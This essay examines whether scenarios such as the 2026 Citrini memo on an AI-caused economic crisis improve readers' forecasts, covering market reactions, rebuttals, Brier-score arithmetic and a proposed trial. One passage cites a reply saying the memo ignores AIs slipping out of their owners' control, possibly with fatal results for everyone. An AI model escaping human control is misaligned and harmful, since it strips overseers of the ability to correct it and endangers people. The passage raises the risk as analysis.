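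Gregory and Anne Duran reviewed this research in a chapter of J. Scott Armstrong's handbook *Principles of Forecasting* (2001). They treat scenarios as a way to get people to accept an existing forecast. They recommend concrete examples, events linked by causes, and asking clients to picture themselves in the situation, techniques that would work just as well for a bad forecast. *AI 2027* uses the first two.

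Newspaper stories seem to have a similar effect on investors. The Office of Financial Research's *Economic Narratives Shape How Investors Perceive Risks* (2023) summarises a study in which investors thought a stock market crash was more likely the day after newspapers ran stories about crashes. When asked to describe the market, they also repeated phrases from those articles. Journalists write about crashes when markets look dangerous, so some of the investors' fear may have been justified.

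Imagining an event can make it seem less likely if the event is hard to picture. In 1985 Cialdini, Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students who read about familiar symptoms such as headaches thought they were more likely to catch it, but those who struggled to picture vague symptoms such as an inflamed liver thought they were less likely to. A response scenario that readers can't picture could therefore make the response seem less likely.

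The claim that the effect is unrelated to real likelihood is harder to apply to published scenarios. Carroll assigned participants a winner to imagine, so the shift in their beliefs could not reflect evidence about the election. Scenario authors choose their endings, and a reader who thinks an author is well informed can reasonably treat the choice as weak evidence. But authors also choose endings for drama or because they want them to happen.

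### When a shift helps

If an event has a true probability p and a reader gives it a probability q, the reader's expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The final term does not depend on the reader's forecast, so only the distance between q and p affects the expected score. Moving q from 0.3 to 0.6 improves the expected score only if p is above 0.45, the midpoint.

| True probability | Expected score at 0.3 | Expected score at 0.6 |
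|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.22 |

For an event that can happen only once, p has to mean the probability that today's evidence best supports, and people will disagree about that too.

A story with no information in it can still improve a reader's forecast if it happens to move the forecast toward the truth without overshooting too far. Most forecasters expected too little AI progress in 2025, so a vivid story about fast progress could have made them more accurate by luck.

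Scoring forecasts on many questions helps distinguish learning from luck. Suppose a reader gives each of ten events a 50% chance, and five of them will happen. The reader's average Brier score is 0.25. A story that raises all ten estimates to 70% worsens the average to 0.29. Information that raises only the estimates for the five events that will happen to 70% improves it to 0.17. A response scenario does more than persuade if readers raise their estimates more for the events that happen than for those that don't.

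### A memo from June 2028

In February 2026 a scenario about the economy drew enough replies to compare. Citrini Research, James van Geelen's investment research firm, published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known by its headline, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", on Sunday 22 February. The firm wrote it with the investor Alap Shah, who had the original idea. The preface describes it as "a scenario, not a prediction", and the ending says that some of it certainly won't happen.

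The scenario is written as a memo dated 30 June 2028, when American unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak.

The trouble starts when companies find that AI can write much of the software they used to buy and demand discounts. They also lay off office workers, which hurts software firms that charge per user, because a customer that cuts 15% of its staff cancels 15% of its licences. The software firms respond by cutting their own staff and spending the savings on AI.

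In the memo, the same thing happens in other industries. Office workers hold half of America's jobs and account for about three-quarters of its discretionary spending, so a 2% fall in their employment cuts that spending by 3–4%. Companies with weaker sales buy more AI to protect their profits, and lay off more people. AI shopping agents find the cheapest delivery service and avoid card fees, which hurts DoorDash and Mastercard.

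Debt then turns a recession into a crisis. Software companies default on loans held by life insurers, regulators make the insurers hold more capital, and markets crash in November 2027. By June 2028, lenders are starting to worry about $13 trillion of mortgages, many of them owed by professionals who had good salaries when they borrowed. Tax receipts are 12% below projections. Congress is debating payments to displaced workers and a tax on AI computing, but has passed neither.

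### Why stocks fell

On Monday 23 February the Dow Jones fell 821 points, or 1.7%, and the S&P 500 fell 1%. *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives several other reasons investors had to sell and never mentions the memo. Over the weekend President Trump had raised a new tariff from 10% to 15%, after the Supreme Court struck down earlier ones. Snowstorms hurt airlines, and Novo Nordisk fell 16.4% in New York after a disappointing drug trial. A new Anthropic tool that finds security flaws in code had been hurting cybersecurity companies, including CrowdStrike, which fell 9.8%.

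Wealth Professional's *Stocks discover there is no "Liberation Day" from tariffs or AI risk* reported that IBM fell 13% after Anthropic described new programming features. It also said that people on trading floors were citing the Citrini memo as a factor.

The timing gives some support to the view that the memo contributed to the fall. In *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, a same-day note for Interactive Brokers, Steve Sosnick (2026) observed that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and briefly rose before fears about AI hit software and then financial stocks. Traders had known about the tariffs since Saturday, but they could also have read the memo on Sunday. In CBS News' *Dow slides nearly 800 points as AI and tariff risks rattle investors*, the analyst Adam Crisafulli blamed worries about AI and said tariffs weren't driving the fall.

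The spread to financial companies also fits the memo, which is largely about lenders and payment firms. But investors had been selling these shares for weeks. Blue Owl Capital, which lends to software companies, lost 3.4% that day and had already lost more than a quarter of its value since January.

Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. Even if the memo caused the whole fall, that wouldn't show that investors believed it, because traders also sell when they expect others to.

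In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio drama about a Martian invasion. He thought the memo contained no new facts and had alarmed investors who were already nervous about tariffs and a possible war with Iran. If he was right, the episode was a large-scale example of the imagination effect.

However, a scenario can inform readers without giving them new facts. Westenberg's *Everything is (going to be) awesome* reports a remark by the blogger Noah Smith that none of the analysts who follow Visa and Mastercard seemed to have thought about AI until the memo came out. Smith was commenting on how moods drive trading. But if he was right about the analysts, the memo had named a variable missing from their forecasts, and some investors had a good reason to change their minds.

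### The reply with data

Two days after the memo, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal by its strategist Frank Flight, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). It reports that unemployment was 4.28% and job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier. Surveys showed that the share of people using AI at work every day was steady, without the sudden growth that would come before mass layoffs.

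These figures are good evidence that the crisis had not begun, but weaker evidence about 2028, because in the memo the job market doesn't visibly weaken until late 2026. The memo also states that the destructive cycle hadn't started.

Flight's economic argument applies more directly. He lists five conditions that must all hold for AI to cause a lasting fall in demand: adoption speeds up a lot, AI replaces nearly all labour, governments don't respond with spending, investment doesn't absorb the extra profits, and computing power grows without limit. He gives these factors without offering a rival scenario.

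Flight also objects that output can't keep rising while total spending collapses, because every dollar of output is a dollar somebody spends or invests. This is a fair criticism of the memo's "Ghost GDP", output that never reaches ordinary people, but it doesn't refute the whole scenario, since output in the memo is falling by the middle of 2027.

The dispute then depends on what owners do with their profits. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), published the following month, formally models how companies automate even though they all foresee that this will reduce demand. Suppose ten identical companies sell to one another's workers. Each can replace a worker paid $60,000 with AI that costs $40,000, and each worker spends $50,000 a year on the ten companies' products. A company that replaces one worker saves $20,000 and loses only $5,000 in sales, its tenth of that worker's spending. But if all ten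 do it, each saves $20,000 and loses $50,000 in sales.

In the model's basic version, owners spend none of their profits on these products. Flight would reply that profits don't disappear, because owners spend them, invest them or pay tax on them. The assumption is at least explicit, so a reader who disagrees can change it and work out what happens.

Part of the memo also has a historical precedent. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the "Engels' pause", a period in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when British output per person rose while wages stagnated. Workers missed out on the gains from new machines, as in the memo, but the period is not a precedent for a collapse in demand, since the economy kept growing.

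### Happier stories

Others replied with scenarios. Bloch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* (2026) copies the memo's format and many of its invented headlines but reaches the opposite ending, with unemployment at 3.1% and the S&P 500 above 12,000. Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026) is also optimistic. Chen's *The 2028 Chinese Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is a parody in which China comes through unharmed. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht chose to answer with economics instead of a scenario.

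Bloch's most useful addition is to account for the money that households save. In the memo, AI agents cut estate agents' commissions, insurance premiums and delivery fees, but nobody spends the savings. Bloch estimates that the median household would save $4,000–7,000 a year. On a $420,000 house, for example, a commission two percentage points lower saves the buyer $8,400. Krugman made the same point in a sentence, writing that lower prices would raise other people's real incomes and spending.

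In the memo, a product manager's income falls from $180,000 to $45,000. If the average household saved $5,500, about 25 households' savings would make up for that loss. By this rough comparison of the two stories' numbers, the savings could support total spending if fewer than about 4% of households lost that much, but not if many more did.

Even that gives Bloch too much credit, because the $8,400 a buyer saves is income that an estate agent loses. Bloch describes buyers spending it on furniture but leaves out what the agents stop buying. Total spending rises only if the buyers spend more of the money than the agents would have, or if the agents find other work.

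Much of the rest of Bloch's scenario repeats Citrini's story with luckier outcomes. Citrini's product manager loses her job and drives for Uber, while Bloch's starts a business and soon earns more than her old salary. Bloch writes that she was typical by mid-2027, but offers no reason to expect this beyond the falling cost of starting a company. Citrini had already considered new jobs and argued that AI would be able to do those too.

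The two stories are also hard to tell apart until 2027. Both have job openings falling below 5.5 million in October 2026 and the software company Zendesk failing to meet its loan terms in September 2027, so neither event would be evidence for one over the other. They clearly diverge in the summer of 2027, when unemployment is falling in Bloch's version while new claims for unemployment benefits reach 487,000 a week in Citrini's.

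### Which replies named something missing

In the subtitle of his Noahpinion reply, *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, Smith promises that "we know how to deal with it" if AI does crash the economy. Flight also relied on government spending. But Citrini Research had already included a policy response, and the critics were disputing its assumption that the response would be slow. That assumption is open to challenge, since Congress spent enormous sums within weeks of the pandemic's arrival in 2020. Citrini Research answers that everyone knew the pandemic was temporary.

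Bloch doesn't test this assumption either. Congress is just as slow in the optimistic version, and the economy recovers without its help. The government doesn't send out money quickly in either story, although two of the main critics treated fast payments as a likely way to avoid the crisis.

The memo does omit upward pressure on the price of AI. In its scenario, AI gets steadily cheaper, even though a leading maker of power turbines has sold out until 2040 and the main chip manufacturer is running at more than 95% of capacity. Flight argues that mass automation would push up the price of computing power until people were cheaper for some tasks.

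The memo's examples give two very different estimates of how far the price of AI would have to rise before replacing workers stopped saving money. In one, an AI agent that costs $200 a month replaces the $180,000 product manager, so its price could rise 75-fold before the manager became the cheaper option. In the other, a company cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI spending from $5 million to $20 million. If AI cost twice as much, the company would spend $110 million on payroll and AI with or without the layoffs, so it would have no reason to lay anyone off.

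A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Citrini's Scenario Is a Great but Deeply Flawed Thought*, pointed out that nobody in the memo loses control of the AIs, an omission that economists had overlooked. By 2028 these AIs are smarter than almost all people at almost everything and carry out research projects lasting weeks. According to the reply, everyone would probably die in such a world. An investment memo can reasonably leave out human extinction, but an AI that its owners couldn't control would affect the stock market too.

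| Factor | Who raised it | How Citrini Research treated it | What the reply did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government spending | Citadel Securities, Noahpinion | Proposals stuck in Congress | Disputed the value |
| Price of AI | Citadel Securities | Keeps falling | Named an unstated fixed condition |
| Households' savings from lower prices | Krugman, Bloch | Prices fall, but nobody spends the savings | Named an omission |
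| New businesses and jobs | Bloch | AI does the new jobs too | Disputed the value |
| Debts of people who lose income | Krugman | Central to the crisis | Disputed the value |
| Loss of control over AI | *Citrini's Scenario Is a Great but Deeply Flawed Thought* | Absent | Named an omission |

Krugman's point about debt comes closest to identifying what the two sides should argue about. He wrote that AI could cause a recession only if the people and companies it hurt were heavily in debt. He saw no evidence that they were, but the second half of the memo gives reasons to think they are.

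Essays and forum posts named every missing factor in the table. The counter-scenario developed one of them, household savings, in much more detail, but Krugman had raised it in one sentence. This is some evidence for the sceptic, because the information in the replies didn't depend on anyone telling a story. But a story did prompt the replies, and the LessWrong post quotes a saying that the best way to get the right answer is to publish the wrong one.

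### Forecasts that change what happens

The Brier calculation assumes that the probability stays fixed while people change their minds. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI forecasts can change what they are meant to predict. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may discourage investment or make governments complacent.

The RAND team's example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular rate. It began as a description of a trend, but the semiconductor industry then planned around it, and companies worked to keep up because they expected their competitors to. Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The RAND team considers this useful because a shared expectation let many companies coordinate their research.

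A warning can also prevent what it describes. Suppose a banking crisis has a 40% chance of happening if nobody forecasts it, and for every 10 points of probability that forecasters announce, the government makes preparations that cut the real chance by 5 points. If they announce 40%, the chance falls to 20% and their forecast is wrong. The only forecast that stays accurate after publication is about 27%, because the preparations it prompts cut the chance by about 13 points, from 40% to 27%.

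The most useful forecast is now different from the most accurate one. Forecasters who announced an 80% chance of a crisis would reduce the actual chance to zero, so their forecast would be badly wrong but would do the most good, at least until the government noticed the exaggeration. If the government then stopped listening, the next crisis would have its full 40% chance of happening.

A successful warning is difficult to score because it helps prevent the event it predicts. A forecaster who gives a crisis a 40% chance and helps prevent it gets a Brier score of 0.16, while one who says 5% and helps nobody gets a better score of 0.0025. Asking for the chance of a crisis if the government does nothing would be fairer, but that forecast can't be scored if the government acts.

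A scenario can also help cause what it describes. Lenders who had read about Zendesk's imaginary default might charge software companies more for loans, which would make real defaults more likely. Officials who read a takeoff narrative in which China steals a model and races ahead might decide to race first.

*Plan A* uses this effect openly. Scott Alexander, who wrote part of it, explained on Astral Codex Ten that it assumes America makes only good decisions, while China and everyone else pursue their own interests as they normally would. He remembers Daniel Kokotajlo describing it as a floor, so that when politicians propose to ban data centres or retrain workers, voters can ask where the proposal leads and whether that is as good as *Plan A*. Alexander also cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in a crisis and is shaped by whoever has a plan ready.

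*Plan A* centers on an agreement between the United States and China to monitor each other's AI computing, designed to hold up even if each side tries as hard as it can to cheat. If the scenario convinces officials in both countries that such an agreement could work, they become more likely to negotiate one, so it would make little sense to give *Plan A* a Brier score, which measures the accuracy of probability forecasts.

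But officials who overestimate the chance of an agreement could neglect what they would need if none were reached. The AI Futures Project therefore has to persuade readers with claims they can check, because an inspiring story alone would not protect them from this mistake. It estimates, for example, that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. An expert in chip supply chains can dispute those figures, and if the hidden share were 15%, the scenario's slow and careful decade might be too long.

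### A study that could settle it

Researchers could test the sceptic's argument with a randomised trial of three groups. One group would read only a scenario, such as the Citrini memo. The second would read the scenario and a response to it. The third would read the scenario and a plain list of the factors the response adds, with a sentence or two on how each works and no characters, dates or ending. All three groups would then forecast questions that resolve within a year.

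If a response scenario improves forecasts compared with the original alone, the improvement could come from the new factors or from imagining a second future, as it did for the baseball fans in Hirt and Markman's study. Telling these explanations apart requires a group that gets a list of the factors without the story, which earlier experiments lacked.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
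| The response and the list improve accuracy equally | Naming the factors helps, and the story adds nothing |
| The response improves accuracy more than the list | The story helps readers work out what the factors lead to |
| The response changes forecasts more than the list but makes them no more accurate | The story persuades beyond the information in it |
| Neither improves accuracy | The factors didn't matter to these questions, or readers couldn't use them |

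The sceptic's premise that imagination persuades regardless of likelihood needs a separate test. For some readers, the researchers could build both the response and the list around factors that a panel of economists had judged unimportant. If a response about a trivial factor changed readers' views as much as one about the price of AI, the sceptic would have a strong case. The researchers would have to choose the factors and write all the texts before anyone knew the outcomes, and have an outsider check that the list and the response contained the same information.

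The questions should cover some outcomes that the missing factors affect and some that they don't. After reading about household savings, people should change their forecasts of consumer spending but not of the date of a drug approval. If they become more optimistic about both, the scenario has changed their general mood.

The study would need about 400 readers in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.01 between the groups' Brier scores at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that readers' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.05. A study of this size is affordable, and small enough that the readers' changed beliefs wouldn't affect the economy they were forecasting.

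Adding readers can't make up for having too few independent events, however. If a recession began during the year, it would settle the questions on unemployment, spending and defaults together, and the group with the gloomier forecasts would score better. The researchers would have to repeat the study with several scenarios on unrelated subjects, or over several years. They could still score only near-term questions, such as whether AI prices keep falling, so readers might learn a lot about the next twelve months and still misjudge the scenario's ending.
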